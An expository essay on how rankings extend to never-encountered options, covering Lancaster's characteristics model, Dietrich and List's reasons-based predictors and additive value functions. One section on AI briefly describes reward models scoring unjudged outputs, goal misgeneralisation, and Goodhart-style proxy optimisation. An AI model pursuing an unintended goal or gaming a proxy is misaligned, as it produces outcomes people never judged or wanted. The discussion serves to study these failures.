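# Extending preferences to novel outcomes through shared characteristics, and where the extension fails

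## The problem of valuing something never encountered

An agent can rank something it has never encountered by the characteristics it shares with things the agent already knows. Someone who has never eaten a quince can judge whether to buy one after learning that it is a hard, sour, fragrant fruit, because she has encountered those qualities elsewhere. Kelvin Lancaster's *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1966) built a theory of demand on this idea, partly to deal with newly invented goods, which the standard theory of his day could not handle. Philosophers later used the same idea to explain where preferences come from. AI systems take the same step when they apply preferences learned from people to situations outside their training.

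### Options and rankings

An option is anything an agent can rank or choose. In consumer theory the options are bundles of commodities and services, but agents can also rank outcomes that aren't for sale. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Marty, who may have preferred that Hillary Clinton become president in 2008, that Apple stock double in value, or that no hurricane hit Puerto Rico.

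A preference ordering is a complete and transitive ranking of options. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, write x ≽ y for "the agent likes x at least as much as y". The ordering is complete if, for any two options, at least one of x ≽ y and y ≽ x holds. Both hold when the options are tied. The ordering is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. When a preference ordering covers a finite set of options, an economist can represent it with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options and equal numbers to ties. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as 300, 7 and 1.

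Completeness is a strong assumption even for familiar things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in many everyday cases people neither have nor need complete preferences. A person picking one of five objects can take her favourite without ranking the other four. But the new-goods problem arises even for someone with complete preferences over everything she knows.

### Lancaster's complaint

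Suppose a person ranks tea above coffee and coffee above milk, and then a fourth drink comes on the market. She could rank it above tea, below milk, or in either of the two gaps, or she could rank it equal to any of the three, which makes seven possible positions. All seven are consistent with her ranking of the first three drinks, and her preferences can be complete and transitive whichever one she chooses. Lancaster objected to traditional demand theory because a complete ranking of n goods implies nothing about good n+1.

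The same holds when the options are quantities of goods. Traditional theory describes a consumer by a function U(q₁, …, qₙ), which gives a utility to every bundle containing q₁ units of the first good, q₂ of the second, and so on. Once good n+1 arrives, we need a new function, V(q₁, …, qₙ, qₙ₊₁), to describe her. Her earlier choices reveal how V orders bundles in which qₙ₊₁ is zero, because those are the bundles she had before. But how much coffee she would give up for a first cup of the new drink also depends on the value of V for bundles in which qₙ₊₁ is above zero, and she has never had a choice that included such bundles.

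Lancaster argued that it has no predictive value to assume consumers already have a utility function over every possible good, including those not yet invented. No choice made before a good existed could have revealed the part of the function that covers it, so the assumption is consistent with any behaviour towards the new good. An economist who relies on it has to wait until the good goes on sale and record what people do.

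A cost-of-living index compares the least a household must spend in two periods to reach the same level of well-being. In *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, Bresnahan and Gordon (1996) ask what "the same level of well-being" can mean when the second period has products that the first did not. They imagine a person choosing whether to spend a thousand dollars from the Sears catalogue of 1893, at 1893 prices, or from the 1993 catalogue, at 1993 prices. Official indexes implied that prices had risen more than tenfold between those years. Bresnahan and Gordon guess that most people would say they needed only three, five or seven times the 1893 income to maintain the same standard of living, because the later catalogue held so much that no one in 1893 could buy at any price. The difference affects public finances because many US benefits and parts of the tax code are tied to the consumer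 price index. On the congressional figures they cite, an index growing one percentage point more slowly would have cut the federal deficit by $634 billion from 1996 to 2005.

### Characteristics, profiles and value functions

Lancaster addressed this problem by attaching preferences to the characteristics of goods. A characteristic is a property of an option that can matter to its value, such as the sugar in a drink or the speed of a train. Philosophers usually call it a "property", and machine-learning researchers usually call it a "feature". Dietrich and List, who credit Lancaster with the idea in consumer theory, work with characteristics that an option either has or lacks, such as being vegetarian. Most characteristics that interest economists, however, come in amounts.

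An option's profile is the full list of its characteristics, with the amount of each. Applied decision theory has long described options this way. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains that multi-attribute utility theory represents an option with relevant properties A, B and C by the list (A, B, C), and treats combinations of properties as the ultimate objects of preference.

Lancaster illustrates this change with a grey Chevrolet and a red one. An economist who attaches preferences to goods must first decide whether these are two goods or one. If they are two, the theory relates them no more closely than a car and a loaf of bread, so a buyer's long history with grey Chevrolets is no guide to what she would pay for a red one. If they are one, the theory cannot account for a buyer who will pay extra for red. An economist who attaches preferences to characteristics does not have to decide.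 The two cars have the same size, power and comfort but differ in colour, so a buyer's valuations of them differ only by what the colour is worth to her, if anything. Bresnahan and Gordon use a similar pair, a light blue and a dark blue 1995 Ford Escort, as a case where novelty is trivial. They treat the two as perfect substitutes, so a light blue model priced a hundred dollars above the dark blue one would find few buyers, if any.

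The change is larger when the goods look nothing like each other. Whale-oil lamps, gaslight and the electric bulb came from advances in separate industries (shipping, mining and Edison's electrical work), but households used all of them to make light. Someone who knew what an hour of reading after dark was worth to a family in the age of oil lamps knew something relevant to valuing the bulb before it existed.

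A value function is the rule that turns a profile into a score or a place in a ranking. In a small example from Dietrich and List, an agent chooses among four cakes and cares about whether a cake is sweet and whether it is healthy. She ranks the sweet and healthy cake first, then the one that is only healthy, then the one that is only sweet, and last the cake that is neither. Her ranking of cakes is based on a ranking of combinations of properties, which Dietrich and List call her weighing relation. Two points for health and one for sweetness would reproduce it, with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, but so would other numbers.

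In this account, the weighing relation stays fixed, but the properties the agent attends to can change. If she considers only sweetness, she is indifferent between the two sweet cakes, even though only one is healthy. A person who has had gallstones may start to choose food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich. Two people can therefore know the same facts about an option and still rank it by different properties.

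Extending preferences means taking a value function fitted to known options and applying it to an option never encountered before. A person or machine lists the new option's characteristics, applies the weights inferred from past choices, and acts on the resulting score.

Zhang and Coppin (2018) review research on food decisions in *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices*. They write that a person has no stored value for an unfamiliar option and has to construct one on the spot from links between the option and her past experience. She can recall particular occasions, such as the last mousse she ate and how she liked its texture, or use general knowledge, such as how much sugar and fat an ice cream contains. The second method is close to Lancaster's, since it reduces a complicated choice to a few core attributes that the new food shares with known ones.

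### Three kinds of novelty

A tenant has lived in several flats of between 30 and 70 square metres, with journeys to work of between 10 and 50 minutes. The small flats were near the centre and the large ones far out, as is common. If we plot each flat's size against its travel time, the points lie in a band running from small flats with short journeys to large flats with long ones. A new home can fall outside her experience in three ways.

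A novel outcome can have an amount of a familiar characteristic outside the range a person has experienced. Someone considering a flat two hours from work may know what travelling is like and have views on the difference between ten minutes and fifty, but two hours is much longer than the journeys she is used to. The jet aeroplane was new to travellers in this way, at least in speed, because it was faster than the trains and piston-engined planes they knew.

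A novel outcome can also be a new combination of characteristics that are each familiar to a person but that she has never judged together. For example, she may know flats of 70 square metres and flats ten minutes from work, but none that is both. Bresnahan and Gordon explain the high value that people placed on the car in this way. They compare means of transport by cost, speed, by-products, comfort, and flexibility about when and where one travels. Horses were flexible but slow, dirty and expensive to keep. Railways were fast and comfortable over long distances but tied to a timetable and a track. The car combined the speed of railways with the flexibility of horses, which Bresnahan and Gordon call a "previously unavailable combination of features". In one experiment that Zhang and Coppin describe, participants chose between foods such as tea-flavoured jelly and pea mousse, each made from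 two familiar ingredients that they had never tasted together.

Lastly, the new home can have a characteristic she has never encountered. Suppose it is a houseboat that rocks at night. Her record of flats contains nothing about rocking, so the chart needs another axis. All her earlier homes sit at zero on that axis, just as all of a consumer's earlier bundles contain none of good n+1, so Lancaster's difficulty with new goods can recur with new characteristics. Bresnahan and Gordon's example from medicine is the first antibiotic, since no earlier drug could kill bacteria.

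An option can be new in more than one of these ways, and its classification depends on which characteristics someone has listed. Bresnahan and Gordon see an electronic calculator as a "repackaging" of what slide rules and rotary-electric calculating machines already did, but they think one could argue either side for many of the great inventions. The radio could be a wholly new good, or it could be a faster newspaper, a more versatile player piano and a cheap concert hall with poorer sound. The car, described above as a new combination, can also count as so unlike horses and trains that it deserves its own entry in the utility function. An economist who lists broad characteristics such as "fast, flexible transport" will find less novelty than one who lists engines and saddles.

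Some apparent novelty fits none of these kinds. When fashion moves to low hemlines, shoppers refuse to treat high ones as a substitute, and a few years later they switch back. Bresnahan and Gordon attribute this to a demand for novelty as such. If an economist counted each switch as a lasting gain in welfare, measured welfare would keep rising even though shoppers were only alternating between the same two styles.

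### Why the question arises for AI

Engineers who want an AI system to act on human preferences face the problem that Lancaster described. In one common method, people first compare pairs of the system's outputs and say which is better. The engineers then fit a reward model to the answers. This is a learned function that scores outputs, including ones nobody has compared. The system goes on to produce far more outputs than people judged, and some will be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the cases used to fit the reward model.

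A shopper who misjudges a new drink finds out at the first sip. An AI system that acts on learned preferences can bring about an outcome before anyone has judged it, and that outcome might never have existed if the system had not searched for it.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) note that agents trained by reward will meet real-world situations that were absent from their training. An agent in such a situation may behave erratically, or it may competently pursue an unintended goal that earned high reward in training, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. Brown and Young train agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then test them on pairs of objects that include one colour and two shapes absent from all their training. The training reward does not determine which of two unfamiliar objects an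 agent should prefer, much as a ranking of n goods does not determine where good n+1 belongs.

A proxy is a score, such as a reward model's output, that an agent optimises in place of what people want. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once it becomes a target. For instance, exam results become a poorer guide to what pupils understand when schools start teaching to the exam.

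## Carrying a ranking over to a new option

The extension is easiest to follow in Lancaster's model of demand, because the model assumes that a good's characteristics can be measured and that their amounts are the same for every buyer.

### Lancaster's model

In Lancaster's model, goods yield characteristics in fixed proportions. Three vectors (ordered lists of numbers) describe the consumer's position. The vector x gives the quantities of goods she uses, y gives the levels of her consumption activities, such as making tea with milk, and z gives the amounts of characteristics she gets. Two equations connect them:

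x = Ay

z = By

An activity's column in the matrix A lists the goods that one unit of the activity uses up, such as a tea bag and a splash of milk. Its column in the matrix B lists how much of each characteristic that unit produces, such as warmth or caffeine. The consumer chooses the activities that give her the characteristics z she likes best among those she can afford. Her utility function is U(z), so goods and activities matter to her only through the characteristics they yield.

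If a consumer uses each good on its own, each activity corresponds to one good and the model simplifies to z = Bx, where x is the vector of goods and z the vector of characteristics. Lancaster (1975) uses this version in *The Theory of Household Behavior*. B has a row for each of r characteristics and a column for each of n goods, and the characteristics of a basket are the sum of those of the goods in it.

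A new good adds one column to B. In the version with activities, it also adds a row to A, and every activity that uses the good adds a column to both matrices. U stays the same because it takes amounts of characteristics, which are measured on the same scales as before. In traditional theory, an economist needed a new function V to cover good n+1. Here she needs only r new numbers to compute z for any basket that includes it. A new characteristic, such as the rocking of the houseboat, adds a row to B and an argument to U, so the original difficulty returns.

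Lancaster assumes that the characteristics z a good provides are objective and the same for everyone, while people differ in U, how much they like a given z. This lets a laboratory fill in the new column before anyone has bought the good. The assumption is reasonable for grams of sugar or the speed of a train, but less so for a characteristic such as "wakes you up", since a cup of coffee does less for someone who drinks six a day. An economist can avoid the problem by listing milligrams of caffeine instead, but then caffeine's effect on each drinker becomes part of U, and one person's choices become a poorer guide to another's.

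### A new drink

Suppose drinks have two characteristics, how well they quench thirst and how much they wake the drinker up. Per cup, tea has the profile (3,1), coffee (1,3) and water (2,0). A woman prefers coffee to tea and tea to water. We also assume that she values a drink with profile (z₁,z₂) by the weighted sum w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, with both weights positive.

Tea then scores 3w₁ + w₂ and coffee scores w₁ + 3w₂. Coffee scores higher only if w₂ is greater than w₁, so her preference for coffee over tea shows that she gives more weight to waking up than to quenching thirst. Her preference for tea over water adds no information about the weights, because tea has more of both characteristics and would score higher under any positive weights.

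Now a drink with the profile (2,2) comes on the market. Its score is 2w₁ + 2w₂, which is w₂ − w₁ more than tea's and w₂ − w₁ less than coffee's. It must therefore fall exactly halfway between them, even though she has never tasted it and we don't know her weights.

A drink with the profile (5,0) is different. It quenches thirst better than anything she knows and doesn't wake her up at all. Its score is 5w₁, and its position depends on how much larger w₂ is than w₁. Each row of this table uses weights that fit her preferences among the three old drinks:

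| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Coffee (1,3) | Tea (3,1) | Water (2,0) | New drink (2,2) | New drink (5,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.1) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 2 | 4.2 | 5 |
| (1, 2) | 7 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| (1, 3) | 10 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

The rank of the drink (5,0) depends on the weights. It is above coffee with weights (1, 1.1), below coffee and tied with tea with (1, 2), and below both with (1, 3). It is always above water. A fourth drink has seven possible positions in the ranking, counting ties. The weighted sum leaves only one of them for (2,2) but five for (5,0).

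We can work out which new drinks her old choices let us rank. Let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which a new drink exceeds an old one on thirst and on waking up. The difference between their scores is w₁d₁ + w₂d₂, which equals w₁(d₁ + d₂) + (w₂ − w₁)d₂. We know only that w₁ and w₂ − w₁ are both positive. So the new drink is sure to score higher only if neither d₂ nor d₁ + d₂ is negative and at least one of them is positive. Compared with coffee, the drink (5,0) has a larger total but wakes her up less, so her old choices don't determine which she prefers.

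One more choice among familiar drinks might settle it. Suppose she prefers one cup of coffee to three cups of water. If amounts add up across cups, as Lancaster assumes, three waters score 6w₁. Coffee must then score more than 6w₁, so it beats the new drink, which scores 5w₁. We still don't know whether the new drink beats tea. Economists who have data on many such choices estimate the weights statistically.

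The weighted sum is a stronger assumption than Lancaster's own. He assumes that preferences over characteristics have the same properties as preferences over goods in traditional theory, including convexity, which means that a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of them. The profile (2,2) is an even mixture of tea and coffee, so under convexity it ranks at least as high as tea, but it could also rank above coffee. A drinker who wants a balance might score each drink by the smaller of its two amounts plus a tenth of how much it wakes her up, which gives 1.3 for coffee, 1.1 for tea, 0 for water and 2.2 for the new drink. The two characteristics interact for her, and the new drink comes first.

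Some predictions need no weights. If tea and coffee both cost £2 a cup, half a cup of each provides (2,2) for £2, so anyone happy to mix them has no reason to pay £2.50 for the new drink, whatever her tastes. Lancaster similarly shows that a consumer choosing among many goods with only r characteristics between them never needs to buy more than r of the goods. But he warns against expecting this of households. In his example with six goods and two characteristics, a household of two buys four goods, two for each member, although a single person would need only two. Purchase records often cover households, so an economist who fits one value function to these records may infer preferences that no one in the household has.

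### Which characteristics the agent attends to

Lancaster's model assumes that the economist and the consumer see the same profile of characteristics. Dietrich and List (2016) drop this assumption in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* because what people attend to can change, as it did for the person with gallstones. To predict what a shopper will do, an analyst has to work out both which characteristics she attends to and how she ranks them.

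In their framework, a context includes a set of options and can also include other circumstances, such as the music playing in the shop. The analyst lists characteristics that might matter. Some belong to the option itself (low-fat), some to the context (the shop stocks premium brands), and some to the relation between the two (the cheapest yoghurt on display).

The analyst then attributes a *reasons structure* to the agent. It consists of a function M, which gives the set M(K) of "motivationally salient" characteristics for each context K, and a ranking of bundles (sets of characteristics). The agent sees each option as the bundle of salient characteristics it has in that context, and chooses an option whose bundle ranks highest. The ranking, like the weighing relation in the cake example, is the same in every context. M(K) can differ between contexts only if they differ in some characteristic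 of the context itself, so the analyst can't explain a choice that doesn't fit by supposing that what is salient to the agent changed for no reason.

Dietrich and List illustrate this with guests choosing fruit at a dinner party, an example adapted from the economist Amartya Sen. Polite Pauline won't take the last fruit of its kind, but otherwise prefers larger fruit. For her, the salient characteristics are size and being polite to take, and she ranks every polite bundle above every impolite one. Offered two small apples and one big banana, she takes an apple. Weak-willed William behaves like Pauline unless the basket contains chocolate-covered fruit. The smell makes him forget his manners, so politeness drops out of M and he takes the largest fruit. He and Pauline have the same ranking of bundles, but they attend to different parts of it when chocolate is around.

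### Cautious and courageous prediction

Suppose an analyst has watched a guest choose from two baskets. The first held two small apples and a big banana, and the second held the same fruit plus a small fig. Both times the guest took an apple. The analyst's list of characteristics includes size, politeness, whether a fruit is organic and whether the basket offers chocolate-covered fruit. Neither basket held any organic or chocolate-covered fruit. Pauline's reasons structure explains both choices, so the analyst attributes it to the guest.

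Dietrich and List define three predictors that extend such a structure to new contexts. The table gives each predictor's predictions for four new baskets. A dash means the predictor doesn't apply.

| New basket | Cautious | Semi-courageous | Courageous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two small plums, one big mango | plum | plum | plum |
| The same, but the mango is organic | – | plum | plum |
| Two small apples, one big banana, one small chocolate-covered pear | – | – | apple |
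| Two big bananas, one small fig | – | – | – |

The *cautious* predictor applies only when the new context offers the same bundles of characteristics as an observed one, counting every characteristic on the analyst's list. The plums and the ordinary mango are new options, but their listed characteristics are identical to those of the apples and the banana in the first observed basket.

The *semi-courageous* predictor ignores differences in characteristics that aren't salient. The new context must share all its context characteristics with some observed context, and the options as the agent perceives them must match those in some observed context, though not necessarily the same one. An organic mango meets these conditions because, on the analyst's account, the guest doesn't consider whether fruit is organic.

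The *courageous* predictor also ignores differences between contexts unless they are "causally relevant". A context characteristic is causally relevant if its presence or absence can change what is salient to the agent. In the observed baskets the guest attended to the same things each time, so the analyst has found no causally relevant characteristics, and the courageous predictor ignores the chocolate. The remaining options are a polite small fruit, an impolite small fruit and an impolite big one, as in the second observed basket, so it predicts an apple.

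Dietrich and List prove a theorem about when each predictor is accurate, meaning that it gives the agent's true choices in every context it covers:

- The cautious predictor is accurate if some reasons structure explains all the agent's choices, including those no one has observed. It need not be the structure the analyst fitted, because any agent with a reasons structure treats two baskets alike when they match on every listed characteristic.
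- The semi-courageous predictor is accurate if an extension of the fitted structure explains all the choices.
- The courageous predictor is accurate if such an extension explains all the choices and has no causally relevant context characteristics beyond those the analyst has already identified.

These conditions can fail. Suppose the guest cares most about organic food but has never been offered any. She will then take the organic mango, and the semi-courageous prediction will be wrong. The fitted structure left out a salient characteristic, so no extension of it can explain her choice. Or suppose the guest is William. An extension of the fitted structure explains his behaviour, but it has to add chocolate as a causally relevant characteristic. The semi-courageous predictor makes no mistake about him, but the courageous one makes a wrong prediction, since he takes the banana from the third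 basket.

All three conditions concern choices that the analyst hasn't seen, so she can't verify them from her data. Dietrich and List argue that she has better grounds for believing them when the observed contexts are numerous and representative, ideally something like a random sample of the contexts she wants to make predictions about. Two baskets of fruit are very weak evidence by this standard. If no observed context included luxury goods, for example, she can't tell from her data whether their presence changes what the agent attends to.

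None of the predictors applies to the fourth basket, which offers two big bananas and a small fig. The guest has been offered big fruit and fruit that was polite to take, but never a fruit that was both. Even the courageous predictor, as Dietrich and List define it, requires the options as perceived to match those of an observed context. They mention in a footnote that one could instead require only that the fitted ranking put one of the available bundles on top. That would help when a new basket rearranges bundles whose order the analyst already knows, but not with the bananas, because past choices don't determine where the bundle "big and polite" ranks. The earlier paper by Dietrich and List similarly shows that the agent's preferences determine her ranking of bundles only for pairs that occur together among her alternatives, so two rankings can agree about those pairs and disagree about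 everything else.

Most people would still guess that the guest takes a banana, because they assume that size and politeness both count in a fruit's favour, whatever else is true of it. This may well be right, but the record of choices doesn't establish it. The weighted sum also went beyond the record, and without it we couldn't have placed the drink (2,2) between tea and coffee. We would need a similar assumption to predict how the tenant would rank a large flat near the centre, since she has never seen one. Dietrich and List's predictors would extend her ranking to a newly built flat that matched her old ones in everything she attends to, but not to one with a combination of size and travel time that she has never had to rank.

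### Several lists, one record

Even for a familiar bundle, the prediction depends on which characteristics the analyst has listed, and different lists can fit the same choices equally well. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste. If the coffee always comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, an analyst could explain every choice by taste, by the colour of the cup, or by both. If the person is then offered tea in a red cup or coffee in a blue one, an analyst who listed only taste will predict coffee, and one who listed only colour will predict tea.

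Explanations can also differ in whether the agent's attention changes. Chocoholic Coco, another of Dietrich and List's guests, picks a fruit at random unless the basket contains chocolate-covered fruit, in which case he takes the largest. Coco may attend to size only when he smells chocolate, or he may always attend to both size and chocolate but rank all bundles without chocolate equally. He would make the same choices from every basket on either account, and Dietrich and List prove that any reasons structure has an equivalent in which attention never changes.

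An analyst with a limited record may still get different predictions from the two accounts of attention. Suppose she has watched Coco choose between big and small fruit without chocolate, but has never seen him offered medium and small fruit without it. If his attention changes, the medium and small fruits look the same to him, as the big and small ones did, and the courageous predictor gives a tie. If his attention never changes, he sees a basket with a medium fruit, a small fruit and no chocolate, which matches no observed basket, so the courageous predictor doesn't apply.

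A longer list of characteristics makes past choices easier to explain, but beyond a certain point it makes the explanation useless for predicting new ones. Dietrich and List consider a list that includes every characteristic of the form "being option x in context K". With such a list, an analyst can explain any choice by supposing that the agent likes being option x in context K. But a new option or context has a new characteristic of this kind, so the analyst can't use the explanation to predict what the agent will choose. Dietrich and List compare drawing up the list to choosing the variables for a regression, where a statistician should be permissive within reason but can leave out, for example, whether the label on a yoghurt has an even number of letters.

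A characteristics model can fit household data well without showing that its list of characteristics is the right one. *Goods versus characteristics* finds that the characteristics model fits real households' choices better on average than the goods model, but only because it has fewer dimensions. The paper concludes that other ways of reducing the dimensions, including other lists of characteristics, might have fitted at least as well.

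Dietrich and List offer three kinds of criteria for choosing among explanations that fit. One counts a characteristic as salient only if it makes an observable difference to choice. To test the colour of the cup, an analyst would offer the same coffee in a cup of another colour, keep everything else the same, and see whether the person still chose it. The circumstances must match too, because a person who buys moisturiser instead of sunscreen on a cloudy day has given no evidence about what she cares about when it is sunny. This test would show that the colour of the cup is irrelevant, but it needs choices in which colour varies separately from taste. If the record contains none and the analyst can't run an experiment, she can't use this criterion to decide between the two explanations.

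Evidence can also come from data other than choices, such as what people report about their reasons or how their brains respond to particular characteristics. Dietrich and List suggest that people may know better what they care about in a situation than which features of the situation made them care. For example, Coco might truthfully tell us that he wanted a big fruit without knowing that the smell of chocolate made him care about size.

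They also recommend parsimony, meaning few salient characteristics, stable attention and a ranking that covers few bundles. These aims can conflict. If Coco always attends to chocolate, his attention is more stable, but he attends to more characteristics. Parsimony also doesn't help the analyst choose between "tastes of coffee" and "comes in a red cup" in the cups example, since the two are equally simple. To choose taste, she has to draw on what she already knows about people and coffee.

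### What makes a characteristic "selected"

Schwarz thinks this difficulty points to a gap in the theory. He calls the characteristics that enter the agent's ranking "selected", and objects that Dietrich and List don't informatively explain what makes a characteristic selected. The colour of the cup predicts the right preferences but isn't the person's reason for them, and nothing in the formal model rules colour out.

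Dietrich and List concede part of this. Their earlier paper treats salience as primitive and leaves psychology to discover which characteristics are salient. Their later test of whether a characteristic makes a difference to choice gives a partial answer, but they intend it only for records with enough variety and leave a general definition to other work. An analyst can apply the test after the fact, but it doesn't explain what selection consists in.

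Schwarz suggests that Dietrich and List could define a characteristic as selected if and only if it is a reason for the agent's preferences. This excludes the colour of the cup. But Dietrich and List could then no longer explain what reasons are by pointing to selected characteristics, which was one of their aims. They also explain some odd behaviour by supposing that people attend to different characteristics at different times, and under this definition they would need a separate argument to link selection to attention.

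The definition would also leave out some of what people call reasons. If someone carries an umbrella because it is raining, the rain is a reason for carrying it. But she values staying warm and dry, and the rain matters because it makes the umbrella a way to do that. Schwarz concludes that Dietrich and List model the reasons that make up a person's values, and leave out facts about how an action would serve those values. An analyst who confuses the two can fit past choices perfectly and still mispredict new ones. For example, if the analyst has watched this person only on rainy days and lists "having an umbrella" as the characteristic that matters, the analyst will predict that she carries one on dry days too.

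## Weighing familiar characteristics in new combinations

The prediction that the dinner guest would take a big banana depends on an assumption that decision analysts call preferential independence. If it holds, they can ask her about size and politeness separately and combine the answers for a fruit she has never been offered. Otherwise, the prediction for the combination can be wrong even when each separate answer is right.

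### When separate judgments add up

Suppose the tenant also cares about street noise. On a quiet street she prefers a flat of 50 square metres, 20 minutes from work, to one of 60 square metres, 40 minutes from work. Size and travel time are preferentially independent of noise if she would have the same preference on a noisy street, and if the same holds for every other pair of flats that differ only in size and travel time. The three characteristics are mutually preferentially independent if, for every subset of them, her ranking of flats that differ only in that subset never depends on the levels of the rest.

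An additive value function has the form

V(x₁, …, xₙ) = v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

where xᵢ is the amount of characteristic i and vᵢ turns that amount into points. The points needn't rise in a straight line, since a tenth extra square metre may be worth less than the first. The weighted sum for drinks was the special case in which every unit of a characteristic earns the same number of points.

Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, state that with three or more characteristics, an additive value function exists if and only if the characteristics are mutually preferentially independent. They credit the theorem to the economist Gérard Debreu, who published it in 1960, and to Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook. The ranking of outcomes also determines the function, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

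The theorem needs further assumptions. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, describes the setting of Debreu's version as a Cartesian product of connected spaces. This means that every amount of one characteristic can occur with every amount of the others, and that amounts vary without gaps. The decision theorist Christophe Gonzales points out that standard theories also require "solvability" for every characteristic, which means roughly that one can adjust each characteristic finely enough to make two options equally good. This excludes yes-or-no characteristics such as being vegetarian. The theorem also starts from a person's preferences over all the combinations, whereas an analyst who wants to extend a ranking knows only some of those preferences.

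With only two characteristics, preferential independence isn't enough. Imagine a tenant who always prefers a larger flat to a smaller one and a shorter journey to a longer one, whatever the other characteristic. She also has these preferences:

- a small flat 20 minutes from work over a medium flat 40 minutes away
- a medium flat 10 minutes away over a large flat 20 minutes away
- a large flat 40 minutes away over a small flat 10 minutes away

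Suppose we give points to each size and each journey. Her first preference requires small plus 20 minutes to beat medium plus 40 minutes, and her second requires medium plus 10 minutes to beat large plus 20 minutes. If we add the two inequalities, "medium" and "20 minutes" appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves small plus 10 minutes beating large plus 40 minutes. Her third preference is the opposite, so no additive function fits her preferences. Any additive ranking must also satisfy the Thomsen condition, a similar requirement for ties. Gonzales gives an example in which independence holds but the Thomsen condition fails because only two characteristics are solvable.

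Even when an additive function exists, an analyst can find the wrong one by asking about each characteristic on its own. Smith and Dyer imagine someone who values a stretch of life by q × √l × u(c), where q is quality of life (1 is perfect health), l is the number of years and u(c) depends on yearly consumption. The three characteristics are mutually preferentially independent, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum that gives the same ranking. But if the analyst asks her which quality is halfway between 0.2 and 1, she will naturally say 0.6. If the analyst then treats years and consumption the same way and adds up the results, the sum is a weighted sum of q, √l and u(c), which can misrank her options.

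For example, with consumption fixed, an analyst might rescale quality (from 0.2 to 1) and the square root of years (from 0 to 50 years) to run from 0 to 1, and give them equal weight. Half a year in perfect health then scores 0.55 and fifty years at quality 0.2 score 0.5, even though by her own values the fifty years are worth twice as much. The correct procedure is to ask her what she would trade. Starting from fifty years, she would give up forty of them to raise quality from 0.2 to about 0.45, and the same forty to raise it from 0.45 to 1, so the halfway point for quality in an additive function is about 0.45. Smith and Dyer note that analysts often skip this step, and that people find the question very hard to answer.

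### How many judgments each form saves

Analysts accept these risks because additivity saves an enormous amount of work. Keeney and Raiffa also describe a multiplicative form, which allows characteristics to interact at little extra cost:

1 + kV = (1 + kw₁v₁)(1 + kw₂v₂) … (1 + kwₙvₙ)

Here each wᵢ is a weight, each vᵢ runs from 0 to 1, and k is a single number that governs how the characteristics interact. With two characteristics, multiplying out gives

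V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + kw₁w₂v₁v₂

Having both characteristics is worth more than the sum of their separate values if k is positive, and less if k is negative. As k approaches zero, the multiplicative form becomes the additive one.

The table shows how many numbers an analyst needs for ten characteristics, assuming that an option with the lowest level of every characteristic scores zero. We can think of each number as one judgment.

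| Form of the value function | Ten yes-or-no characteristics | Ten characteristics with five levels each |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 10 | 40 |
| Multiplicative | 11 | 41 |
| Additive, plus separate terms for every pair | 55 | 760 |
| No restriction | 1,023 | 9,765,624 |

The multiplicative form needs only one more judgment than the additive form because it uses the same k for every interaction, which is a strong restriction. Many people like milk in tea and lemon in tea, but not milk and lemon together. If all three ingredients have positive weights, k would have to be positive for tea with milk and negative for milk with lemon, so no single k fits. Using a separate term for each pair would solve this, but it would require 44 more judgments in the yes-or-no case and still leave out interactions among three or more ingredients.

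Analysts need some restriction when the list of characteristics is long. Smith and Dyer describe a study for the US Air Force that compared 43 concepts for space and air systems using an additive value function with 134 characteristics. Even if each characteristic had only two levels, there would be about 2 × 10⁴⁰ possible profiles.

### A combination missing from the record

Suppose that options can have characteristic a, characteristic b, both or neither. Let a = 1 if an option has a and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for b. The true value function is 2a + 3b − 6ab. The known options have at most one of the two characteristics, so the formula V = 2a + 3b also fits all of them exactly.

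| Option | Fitted score, 2a + 3b | True value, 2a + 3b − 6ab |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| a only | 2 | 2 |
| b only | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 5 | −1 |

An agent that picks the highest fitted score will pick the option with both characteristics, which is the worst of the four. Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, gives an ordinary case with this structure. He likes listening to music (a) and riding his bike (b), but he doesn't like doing both at once.

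The fitted formula goes wrong because ab is zero for every known option. Any function of the form 2a + 3b + kab gives these options the same scores, whatever the value of k, but predicts 5 + k for the option with both characteristics. Collecting a million more judgments of music alone and cycling alone wouldn't narrow down k. The usual check of fitting the formula to part of the data and testing it on the rest wouldn't help either if the test options also lack the combination, because the formula would predict their scores without error.

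More data can make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose the judgments have a standard deviation of 1 and she has a hundred for each of the two single-characteristic options. If she assumes additivity, her 95% confidence interval for the option with both characteristics runs from about 4.7 to 5.3. With ten thousand judgments of each, it would be ten times narrower and still centred on 5. The interval assumes additivity, so it includes her uncertainty about the weights 2 and 3 but not her uncertainty about whether additivity holds.

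A single accurate judgment of the missing option would determine k. If someone tries cycling with music and values it at −1, then k must be −6. Estimating k is harder if a and b come in amounts. A cautious analyst might try a little of each, say a = b = 0.1. The additive formula then predicts 0.5 and the true value is 0.44, so noise could easily hide the difference. The difference is proportional to the product of the two amounts, so it is a hundred times larger when both are 1.

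With amounts, we can also see where preferential independence fails. Each unit of a adds 2 − 6b to the value of an option, so it makes the option better when b is below one third, makes no difference when b is one third, and makes it worse when b is higher. The true function has the multiplicative form with k = −1, because 1 − V = (1 − 2a)(1 − 3b). When all the brackets in a multiplicative function are positive, taking logarithms turns it into a sum that gives the same ranking, as in the example about quality of life. Here both brackets are negative when a and b are 1, so we can't take their logarithms.

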